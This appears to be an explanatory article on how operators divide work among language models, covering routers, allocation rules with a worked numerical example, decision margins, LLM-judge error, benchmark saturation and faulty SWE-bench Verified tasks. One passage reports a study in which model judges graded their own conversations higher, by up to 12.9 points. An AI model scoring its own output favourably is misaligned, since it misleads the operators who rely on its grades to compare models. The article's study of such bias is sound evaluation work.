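# How reliable are benchmark scores and LLM judges for deciding which AI model does which work?

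## How is work divided among models, and what has to be estimated first?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, write and review code, summarize documents and carry out longer jobs with software tools. Hundreds of models are on sale, so an operator, meaning anyone who runs a system built on them, has to choose. An operator's requests usually fall into a few recurring kinds, called workloads, such as support answers or bug fixes. Allocation is the decision about which model handles each workload or each single request.

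To allocate work well, an operator needs to know how well each model does each kind of work. Operators have to estimate this, often from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models) and from the verdicts of other language models that act as judges. But a benchmark task may look little like a customer's question, and a judge can approve an answer that leaves the customer's problem unsolved. If the estimates don't hold for the work a deployed system does, the operator may assign that work to the wrong models.

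### Why not one model for everything?

The most obvious reason to divide work among models is price. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists four models. Fable 5.2, the strongest, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens; Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, Sonnet 5.5 $2 and $10, and Haiku 5.5 $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts under 100,000 tokens. A support question with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer therefore costs about $36 per thousand requests on Fable and 45 cents on Haiku. The gap was wider at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra cost a hundred times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna in September 2026.

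List prices can mislead, though, because the price that matters is that of a whole request, including all its turns and retries. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, a guide to choosing among its models, the more capable ones often need fewer turns and less thinking to get a task right. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it sells expensive models, but operators can check it against their own bills.

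The choice of model also depends on speed. Anthropic's *Models overview* labels Fable "slower" and Haiku "fastest", with Opus and Sonnet in between. A programmer waiting for the editor to complete a line of code needs a fast answer, but a slower model is acceptable for a job that runs overnight.

Models also differ in what they are good at. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected results for 33 models on 21 sets of tasks and found that no model led in every domain. Among 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Intern-S1-mini or Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder or Fin-R1 often led in code, and other models led in logic. The researchers chose these 20 to be similar in size because a larger model typically beats a smaller one in every domain. An operator choosing among the tiers of a single family should therefore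 expect mostly to trade money for quality. However, the evidence for these different strengths is benchmark scores, whose reliability is in doubt.

Dividing work this way is now a sizeable business. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, attributes its growth to worry about AI costs and reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, which gives access to some 400 models. Some customers also want control over which providers see their data.

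### Three places where the choice is made

The simplest arrangement is to assign a fixed model to each workload. GitLab, a software development platform, publishes a table of these assignments for its AI assistant, Duo. As of November 2026, Codestral 25.08 completes code while the programmer types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does one form of code review, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles nearly everything else, from chat to explaining security vulnerabilities. A customer can pick another model for a feature, and that choice stays until someone changes it. Multi-step features have a separate table in GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models*, where the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reviews code and Sonnet 4.6 does the rest.

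A fixed choice is easy to understand and test, but it ignores differences between requests of the same kind. GitLab's *Intelligent Model Selection* (2026), an internal plan the company made public, calls this arrangement "static" and a poor fit for multi-step work, where one large model both looks up a file and does the hard reasoning. GitLab planned to send small steps to small models instead. Before building this, its engineers were to run candidate models on a representative set of tasks to establish baselines for quality, delay and cost.

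A router is a program that picks a model for each request before any answer exists. Microsoft sells one in Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. The router analyzes the whole request, including the operator's standing instructions, the definitions of available tools and the conversation so far. It then estimates which model in its pool would give the best result and forwards the request to that model. The router is itself a small machine-learning model, which Microsoft trained on hundreds of thousands of examples covering question answering, code, mathematics, summaries and other work. The pool keeps changing; in one recent version Microsoft added GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Microsoft recommends using a fixed model instead of the router for workflows that need the same model on every request.

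An agent can also make the choice. Agents are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can hand a side task such as searching a large codebase to a subagent, which works separately and returns a summary. The main agent decides when to delegate by reading a short description of each available subagent, and it can name the model a subagent will use. If it doesn't, the subagent uses the model named in its own definition, which a programmer may have written months before. If the definition names no model either, the subagent uses a general setting or, if there is none, the main agent's own model. One reason Anthropic gives for using subagents is that they can save money by running on cheaper models like Haiku. Anthropic is also testing the reverse arrangement, in which a cheap model does the work and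 consults a stronger one.

An agent or programmer who sends the search to Haiku assumes that Haiku searches well enough, even though Claude Code's settings need not include any quality figures. GitLab's table and Microsoft's router depend on similar assumptions.

### What the operator has to estimate

In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a company with a fixed AI budget. The company knows how much traffic each workload brings and what each model costs, but not how well each model performs on each workload.

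The quality table is based on the target outcome, which is the result the operator values, such as a code change that colleagues merge or a customer whose problem is solved. Each cell holds one model's average target outcome over all the requests in one workload, including requests the model never received. Even perfect records of past traffic would therefore not give these averages directly.

Operators rarely measure the target outcome itself. Instead they collect a recorded score, such as a test pass, a judge's verdict or a click. Khosravi and Huo analyze a log of video recommendations, treating clicks as the recorded score and likes as the target outcome. Likes in that log are 36 times rarer than clicks, which shows why people settle for the substitute. A frequent signal gives a steady average from far less traffic, whether or not it reflects the target outcome.

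Public benchmarks are the cheapest source of estimates for a quality table, because someone else has paid for the runs. Li and colleagues, for example, spent $2,771.84 on access to commercial models and used about 1,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the small ones. Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores, are free to read.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. It can grade a support answer, or pick the better of two, for a fraction of what a person would cost. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey of the field, treats these judges as a scalable stand-in for human preference and lists comparing models among their main uses. Judges also grade some benchmark answers, which accounted for about $500 of the bill that Li and colleagues paid.

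Production logs are useful because they come from real work. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company kept training the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. But in any such log, some default, habit or router had already decided which model got which request. As Khosravi and Huo point out, a cheap model can look competitive simply because it received the easier requests.

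*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams and found that 74% relied on human checks of their agents' work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review outputs. Some sent answers to experts when the judge's confidence was low and spot-checked a random sample of the rest. Human review gives these teams a way to notice a bad judge, which an operator doesn't have when copying a ranking from a leaderboard.

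### Two allocation rules

Khosravi and Huo describe two rules as common in practice for turning a quality table, true or estimated, into an allocation. Here, q(k, j) is the quality of model k on workload j, p(k, j) is its price per request on that workload, w(j) is the workload's share of traffic, and a(j) is the model the operator assigns to workload j.

Under the budget rule, the operator buys the most quality that a fixed sum allows. If B is the budget per request, the operator chooses the assignment a to

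maximize Σⱼ w(j) · q(a(j), j), subject to Σⱼ w(j) · p(a(j), j) ≤ B.

The sums run over all workloads, and each workload gets exactly one model. All workloads share the same budget, so money spent on coding cannot be spent on support, and the operator has to choose the models together. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, and standard software solves versions far larger than a company would need.

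Under the tolerance rule, the operator fixes the quality and minimizes the spending. For each workload, it takes the cheapest model whose quality lies within a tolerance δ of the best one:

a(j) = the cheapest model k for which q(k, j) ≥ maxₖ′ q(k′, j) − δ.

Here k′ ranges over all the models available for that workload. This rule has no overall budget, so each workload is a separate decision, and the total cost is the sum of the costs of the chosen models.

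Microsoft's router applies the tolerance rule to individual prompts. Microsoft says that in the default Balanced mode, the router considers every model within roughly 1% to 2% of the best model's quality for the prompt and picks the most cost-effective one. Cost mode widens the band to about 5% or 6%, and Quality mode picks the top-rated model regardless of cost. These percentages refer to predicted quality, since the router chooses before any model has answered.

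Without a router, people search for the cheapest adequate model by hand. GitLab suggests starting with a fast, inexpensive model, testing it thoroughly on the task and upgrading only where it falls short. Anthropic also describes this approach, but leans towards starting with a strong model and then trying cheaper ones, because when a small model fails, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is the model or the setup, meaning the prompt, tools and other software around it. Both approaches require someone to measure whether a model is good enough for the task.

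### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has three models and three workloads. Quality means the share of requests that end in the target outcome. The table shows true quality, which no real operator sees.

| Model | Price per 1,000 requests | Coding (0.2 of traffic) | Support (0.5 of traffic) | Summaries (0.3 of traffic) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | $10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
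| Medium | $3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Small | $1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Large is best at everything, but its lead over Small shrinks from 0.35 in coding to 0.02 in summaries.

Suppose the company uses the tolerance rule with δ = 0.03. In coding the best quality is 0.80, so a model needs at least 0.77, and only Large reaches that. In support the minimum is 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87, which Medium meets with 0.88 and Small does not. In summaries the minimum is 0.89, all three models meet it, and Small is the cheapest. The correct allocation is therefore Large for coding, Medium for support and Small for summaries.

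Its cost per 1,000 requests is

0.2 × $10 + 0.5 × $3 + 0.3 × $1 = $2.00 + $1.50 + $0.30 = $3.80,

and its average quality is

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.16 + 0.44 + 0.27 = 0.87.

Sending every request to Large would have cost the company $10 per 1,000 requests, with an average quality of 0.886. Dividing the requests among the models saves $6.20 per 1,000 but results in 16 fewer successful requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a failed request costs the company, which it has to judge when choosing δ.

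With a budget of $3.80 per 1,000 requests, the budget rule leads to the same allocation, because none of the other 26 possible assignments reaches 0.87 at that price. A budget cut can move a workload to a more expensive model. If the budget drops to $3.00, the best affordable choice is Medium for everything, with an average quality of 0.853. Moving coding from Large to Medium saves $1.40, and moving summaries from Small to Medium uses $0.60 of that.

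### From a score to an allocation

A real operator has to estimate the nine quality figures from evidence. If that evidence is a public benchmark, the operator infers each model's ability from its score, then its quality on the workload from that ability, and then the allocation from the quality figures.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading a score as evidence of capability is an inference, because it presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. This inference is easy to overlook because a score looks like a measurement. The paper also shows that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

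Even a sound estimate of ability has to hold for the operator's own requests. A model that fixes bugs well in public code may do worse in a company's old, poorly documented codebase. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) concerns what would justify going from a claim about a benchmark to a claim about a deployment.

In the last step, which turns quality estimates into an allocation, a small error can have no effect or a large one. If the company in the example estimates Medium's quality in support at 0.89 instead of 0.88, the allocation stays the same. If it estimates 0.86, the tolerance rule sends half of all traffic to Large, and the bill rises from $3.80 to $7.30 per 1,000 requests.

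## Which errors in the estimates change who gets the work?

In the example, Medium gets the support work under the tolerance rule at any estimated quality from 0.87 to 1, as long as the company's other estimates are right. Similarly, Small doesn't get the work at any estimated quality below 0.87. The company can therefore allocate the work correctly without exact quality estimates.

Khosravi and Huo treat each allocation rule as a map from quality tables to allocations. The possible tables fall into regions, and every table within a region leads to the same allocation. An error changes the allocation only when it puts the estimated table in a different region from the true one.

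One wrong estimate can move several workloads under the budget rule, because that rule compares whole allocations. The tolerance rule checks each workload against its own threshold, such as the 0.87 that Medium needs in support. Suppose the company can spend $3.80 per 1,000 requests and estimates Large's coding quality at 0.71 instead of the correct 0.80. The correct allocation then appears to average 0.852, while using Medium for everything appears to average 0.853, so the company moves both coding and summaries to Medium, although all its estimates for summaries were right. Under the tolerance rule, the same error would have moved only coding.

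Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Routing Should Pay for Itself* that a router choosing a model for each request also needs only to identify the best choice, so further measurements that don't change that choice add little. Two existing routing methods reached 99% of their full accuracy after seeing only 30% and 60% of the available model results. These results assume that the benchmark scores are accurate, so they show that a router can do without many of the scores, but not what happens when the scores are biased.

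### Shared errors and errors that favour one model

Khosravi and Huo prove a lemma about which errors are harmless. Suppose a judge overscores every model by the same amount c on one workload j.

If an error adds c to every model's score on workload j, the same models are chosen under both rules. Under the budget rule, every allocation gives workload j exactly one model, so the estimated average quality of every allocation rises by w(j) · c. Prices don't change, so the same allocations are affordable and the best of them is still the best. Under the tolerance rule, the top score on the workload and the minimum a model must reach both rise by c, so the same models pass and the cheapest of them is the same.

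In the example, adding 0.05 to every model's support score gives Large 0.95, Medium 0.93 and Small 0.85. The minimum rises from 0.87 to 0.92, so Medium still meets it and Small still doesn't. Under the budget rule, every allocation appears better by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the choice of allocation doesn't change.

If the judge favours one model, k, by adding c to its score on every workload, then under the budget rule an allocation's score rises by c times the share of traffic it gives to k. An allocation that uses k heavily can therefore overtake the correct one. Under the tolerance rule, k may pass a minimum score it should have missed. If k becomes the top scorer, it also raises the minimum for its competitors.

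Suppose the company overrates Small by 0.08 everywhere. Small's estimates become 0.53 in coding, 0.88 in support and 0.98 in summaries. Coding stays with Large, and Small already had the summaries. But Small now appears to meet the minimum of 0.87 in support, and because it is cheaper than Medium, the tolerance rule gives it the support work, which is half of all traffic. Small's true quality in support is 0.80 against Medium's 0.88, so average quality falls by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, from 0.87 to 0.83. For every 1,000 requests, the company saves $1 and 40 fewer requests succeed. Under the budget rule, an error of exactly 0.08 ties Small with Medium on support, and a larger error moves the support work to Small.

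Khosravi and Huo show that if a judge overrates a model by the same amount on every workload, the data look the same as if the model really were that much better. Grading more requests with the same judge therefore won't reveal the error.

A judge can also apply one standard to every model and still distort the comparison. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, a model with true quality q receives the score

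0.96 · q + 0.75 · (1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.21 · q.

A weak model gains more from this leniency because it has more bad answers that the judge can wrongly accept. On support, Large would score 0.939, Medium 0.935 and Small 0.918. Large's true lead of 0.10 over Small shrinks to 0.021, which is within the company's tolerance of 0.03, so Small gets the support work. Coding moves from Large to Medium for the same reason, and average quality drops to 0.81.

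The budget rule would still pick the same allocation under this distortion. Every allocation's estimated average becomes 0.75 plus 0.21 times its true average, so their order doesn't change. That holds only if the judge has the same two error rates on every workload and for every model, and Jain and colleagues call even assuming the same rates for every model a strong assumption. The gaps between allocations also shrink to about a fifth of their true size, so smaller additional errors can reverse the order.

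The lemma also depends on one judge grading all the models. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, graded one another's conversations. The average score a judge gave ranged from 0.404 to 0.720, a wider gap than that between the best and worst models. If one judge grades every model, its general leniency cancels out when the models are compared. But in the study's primary runs each model graded its own conversations, so a lenient judge raised only its own score.

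The researchers also measured how much each model favoured itself after adjusting for its leniency and ability. The average was 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model in the study favoured itself most, by 12.9 points, so this case is much like the overrating of Small. These figures come from comparing the judges with one another, so a preference that all eleven shared would look like real ability.

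### The two-solve test

An operator usually has a range for each entry of the quality table. For the budget rule, Khosravi and Huo show that solving the allocation problem twice is enough to find out whether the allocation is the same throughout those ranges.

Suppose every true value lies within e of its estimate q̂(k, j). The operator solves the problem at the estimates and gets allocation a. Let b be any other affordable allocation. Workloads where a and b use the same model contribute equally to both, so only the others matter. On those, the worst case for a is that its own models are e worse than estimated and b's models are e better. Allocation a still does at least as well as b in that case if

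Σⱼ w(j) · [q̂(a(j), j) − q̂(b(j), j)] ≥ 2e · Σⱼ w(j),

where both sums run over the workloads on which a and b differ.

Even if there are thousands of alternatives to allocation a, the operator can test it against all of them with one worst-case table, which lowers every entry that a uses by e and raises every other entry by e. The operator then solves the problem again with this table. If a is still the best affordable allocation, no table within the ranges makes another one better. If a different allocation is now best, better estimates for the workloads where the two differ could change the decision, and Khosravi and Huo use this to choose what to measure next.

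The principle predates language models. Earlier work showed it for particular cases, such as the longest path through a network, and *The interval greedy algorithm for discrete optimization problems with interval objective function* (Prolubnikov, 2020) proved it for a wide class of problems.

Suppose the company's estimates happen to equal the true values, but it knows only that each is within 0.02 of the truth. At $3.80 per 1,000 requests, the first solve gives Large for coding, Medium for support and Small for summaries. The adverse table lowers those three entries and raises the other six:

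| Model | Coding | Support | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Small | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

In this table, the original allocation averages 0.850 and using Medium for everything averages 0.853. This leaves the allocation of coding and summaries unsettled, but both solutions assign support work to Medium. If the company could narrow the possible error to 0.01, the original allocation would score higher in the second solve, 0.860 to 0.853.

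The decision margin is the largest error in the quality table that leaves the allocation unchanged. Khosravi and Huo state it as the full width of the range of allowed error for each entry. In the example, the test begins to fail when errors exceed 0.017 in either direction, so the margin is 0.034. This means the errors for two models on the same workload can differ by up to 0.034.

Under the tolerance rule, the operator can check each workload separately. If the ranges have width η, a model is certain to qualify when its estimated gap to the best other model is at most δ − η, and certain to fail when the gap exceeds δ + η. The choice is settled if some model is certain to qualify and every cheaper model is certain to fail. On support, Medium trails Large by 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, so the margin is only 0.01. An error of just over 0.005 against Medium and an equal error in favour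 of Large would together give Large the work.

### How wide are the margins on real model scores?

Khosravi and Huo measured decision margins for the budget rule on LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues' collection of benchmark results from more than 400,000 recorded instances. They split the data at random in 30 ways and tried seven budgets on each split, for a total of 210 cases. In each case, they widened the ranges until the allocation was no longer settled. They express each budget as a multiple of the lowest feasible spend, which in the running example is $1.00 per 1,000 requests, the cost of sending everything to Small.

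| Budget (multiple of cheapest) | Median decision margin | Cases with a margin of at least 0.02 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.25 | 0.0456 | 21 of 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.0180 | 15 of 30 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | 14 of 30 |
| 3 | 0.0122 | 7 of 30 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 5 of 30 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0 of 30 |
| 12 | 0.0045 | 3 of 30 |

At eight times the cheapest spend, scores would have to be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point to settle the typical case. If the models' scoring errors stayed within 0.02 of each other, 65 of the 210 cases would be settled.

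Margins tend to be wider when the budget is small because fewer alternative allocations are affordable. With $1.25 per 1,000 requests, the company in the example can only afford to use Small for everything, so no error in the quality table can change the decision, though average quality is only 0.76. With $8.00, the best allocation is Large for coding and support and Medium for summaries, but the company can also afford several allocations of similar quality, so the margin falls to about 0.009.

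The link between the margins and the budget is weaker on RouterBench, a similar collection with 11 models. Its median margins were small at every budget, ranging from 0.0023 to 0.0133 with no clear trend.

### How large are the scoring errors?

Khosravi and Huo compared these margins with real scoring errors, using data that contained both a recorded score and a target outcome. For each workload, they subtracted one from the other for every option, then took the spread of the differences across the options. In their main source, a production log, the median spread over eight workloads was 0.128, ranging from 0.095 to 0.173. When they applied a spread of 0.128 to the LLMRouterBench cases, only 1 of 210 stayed settled.

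That production log is the video log mentioned earlier, and it contains no language models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, collected it by inserting randomly chosen videos into the feeds of 27,285 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Khosravi and Huo's analysis uses eight groups of videos in place of the models and clicks in place of likes.

*Touch the Core* (2024), which uses the same data to test recommendation methods, reports that users clicked on 17.62% of the videos. Likes are 36 times rarer, so users liked only about 0.5% of them. Differences in such a low rate can hardly contribute to a spread of 0.128, so almost all of it must come from some groups of videos attracting more clicks than others. This mismatch of scale doesn't arise when a judge grades answers as right or wrong and the target is also right or wrong. The result of 1 in 210 therefore shows what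 would happen if judges' errors were as large as the difference between clicks and likes, but not that they are that large.

Khosravi and Huo's other figure does come from language models. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge pairs of answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to the appendix, they compared the judge's scores with the human votes for each of 48 models on each workload, then took the spread across models as before. The median spread was 0.336. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduced it only to 0.330.

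The harmful kind of error, differences between models that persisted across workloads, made up 53.4% of this error. The median was 13.0% when the researchers shuffled the data to see what chance would produce.

A spread of 0.336 would leave at most the same single case settled, but there are reasons to expect smaller errors in practice. A spread over 48 models is usually wider than one over the three or four on an operator's shortlist. GPT-4o mini is also an old and weak judge by late-2026 standards, and votes between two answers aren't on the same scale as the mostly right-or-wrong scores in LLMRouterBench. Even a judge with a tenth of the error, though, would have a spread of about 0.034, which is larger than the median margin at every budget except the tightest. So there is reason to doubt these allocations even without the video log, although the figure of 1 in 210 depends on it.

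The two-solve test may be too pessimistic, because it allows every entry to be wrong in the most damaging direction at once. Khosravi and Huo repeated the analysis, requiring each model's error to be the same on every workload. The margins grew by about a third, but at a spread of 0.128 the number of settled cases across the two collections rose only from one to two, out of 420. The test is too optimistic in another respect, because the ranges leave out the sampling noise in the estimates.

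### What does a wrong allocation cost?

An unsettled allocation may still be a good one. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the average quality of the allocation chosen under the budget rule is at most 2e below that of the best affordable one. The gap is often smaller, because workloads that stay with the right model lose nothing. In the adverse table above, the company's allocation fails the test, but the better alternative would gain only 0.003, or three more successful requests per thousand.

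Judges also tend to disagree most when models score almost the same, which is when the choice between them matters least. In *ParetoBandit* (2026), a study of routing under a budget, three LLM judges ranked the answers of several models. On the 30% of prompts where the main judge's scores showed a gap of less than 0.05 between models, the judges' agreement on the ranking was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the gap was at least 0.20, agreement was between 0.57 and 0.71. Even on those prompts, the other judges picked the main judge's top model only 50% to 58% of the time, hardly more often than when the gap was small.

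Small losses on individual choices can add up when the estimates are poor throughout. In Khosravi and Huo's replay of LLMRouterBench at eight times the cheapest spend, allocations based on a raw production log reached an average quality of 0.480, compared with 0.526 for allocations based on the true outcomes.

An operator who can't narrow the ranges can assign requests using the lower end of each model's estimated quality range. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on two collections of benchmark tasks, where it raised accuracy by 1% to 14%, depending on how quality was estimated. The method can change the allocation only when some ranges are wider than others, because equally wide ranges lower every estimate by the same amount, which by the lemma has no effect. It penalizes models with little evidence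 behind their estimates, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently overrates one model.

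## What does a benchmark still tell when the top scores are near the maximum?

When decision margins are as narrow as those on LLMRouterBench, an operator often needs to know which of two models is better even if they differ by only a point or two. On many well-known benchmarks, the strongest models now score too close together for an operator to tell, often because they are all near the maximum.

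### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too similar to tell the models apart reliably and are also close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are too similar but not close to that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, is saturated. In the study's data, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit how many questions leak into training data, has stagnated. Its top five models also scored within about a point of each other, but at around 79%.

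Models may tie at 79% because they share a weakness that a later model will overcome, the scoring is noisy, the benchmark contains faults, or the task has no single right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by task and found that most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed a close tie. The mathematics benchmarks with close ties all had near-perfect top scores. Majumdar attributes the writing results to prompts that don't contain enough information to settle what a reader will prefer, so no model can be fully reliable. Inconsistent grading could also produce these results.

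### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top five models bunch together. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and m the number of test items used in the calculation. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the random error that comes from testing on a limited number of items, is

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ].

The researchers divide the gap by this error and convert the result into an index S between 0 and 1:

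R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

S = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger. The researchers call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

The choice of m has a large effect. The researchers set m = √n, where n is the true number of items. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full counts would give the largest ones almost no standard error and therefore very low indices.

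Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and its first and fifth models score 95% and 93%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so

SE = √[(0.0475 + 0.0651) / 22.4] = 0.071,

R = 0.02 / 0.071 = 0.28,

S = exp(−0.28²) = 0.92.

With all 500 items, the standard error falls to 0.015, R rises to 1.33 and the index drops to 0.17. The same scores therefore count as very high saturation with one setting and low saturation with the other.

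The paper also gives a conventional test: two models tie unless the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly that size has an index of 0.02, so most of the "low" category (0.01 to 0.3) consists of ties. In the example, even with all 500 items, the gap would have to be 2.9 points to pass, so the models tie under both settings.

The next table applies the formulas to five benchmarks from the study. The last column uses the full number of items.

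| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with all items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The reduced counts make the index too pessimistic for someone choosing between particular models. With all 2,500 questions counted, a gap of 11.4 points is nearly nine standard errors, but with the reduced count it fails the conventional significance test. The full counts are probably somewhat too optimistic, because they don't account for similarities between questions or differences between repeated runs.

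Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their settings mattered. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Only 18% did when they used the full item counts, and 23% when they left item counts out. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. According to the paper, most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, but MATH-500 would fall from the highest to the second lowest.

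The index also doesn't include the benchmark's maximum score. The researchers use the best score so far instead, which is why LiveBench, with a best score of 79%, has a higher index than MATH-500, at 99%. A high index shows that the top five models' scores are close, but an operator has to look at the scores themselves to see whether the models have mastered the task.

### Which benchmarks saturate?

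Akhtar and colleagues looked for commonly used benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover properties such as language and format. They related the index to 14 properties of the final 60 benchmarks, including age, size and how the questions were written.

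They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high saturation in 14 of those. Because the categories are so sensitive to the settings, these counts are best read as evidence that close ties at the top are common. Some of the scores are also out of date. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 87.7% in the study's example data. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found a best score of 94.1% for the leading models by August 2026.

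In the combined analysis of benchmark properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age is modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend alone was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because adding items reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. A larger test does separate models better, but the study would have shown some link between size and saturation even if size had no effect on the scores themselves.

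Keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation. The researchers conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. One was ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, although Agarwal and Jain found a top score of 92.5% on its second version in August 2026.

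### How many items does a small gap take?

An evaluator who wants to tell a 95% model from a 93% model can calculate how many items the test needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each model answers its own random sample of n items, the requirement is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. For 95% and 93% this gives

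n = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200 items per model.

| True success rates | Items per model |
|---|---:|
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 99% and 97% | 765 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,200 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,300 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |

Detecting a two-point gap between models takes fewer test items when scores are near the maximum than when they are around 80%, because results vary less when a model nearly always succeeds. But scores near the maximum also leave less room for gaps, so two models that both score above 98% can't differ by two points, however different they are on harder work.

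Benchmarks usually give every model the same items, which makes it easier to detect a difference between two models, because only the items on which they disagree reveal one. If the better model alone solves 3% of the items and the weaker one alone solves 1%, the evaluator needs about 780 items, instead of the 2,200 needed when the models get different items. Using the same items gives no advantage if the two models' failures are unrelated.

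An operator may not need this much certainty. With 500 items per model, an evaluator would detect the difference between 95% and 93% only about a quarter of the time. But the better model would still score higher about nine times out of ten, so an operator who has to choose today does better by following the scores than by ignoring them, provided the scores are sound.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

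Errors in the answer key lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 15 of 500 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model can only score higher by giving wrong answers that match the key, for instance because it saw them in training. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including mislabelled answers, ambiguous questions and test items in training data.

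The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix. Tests that the model can't see check whether the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers screened the original tasks, and it became a standard measure for new models.

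In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company checked whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

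In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes that differed in some detail from the original. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

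If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier made a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They based it on a check of 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. Epoch AI, a research organization, still gives that estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

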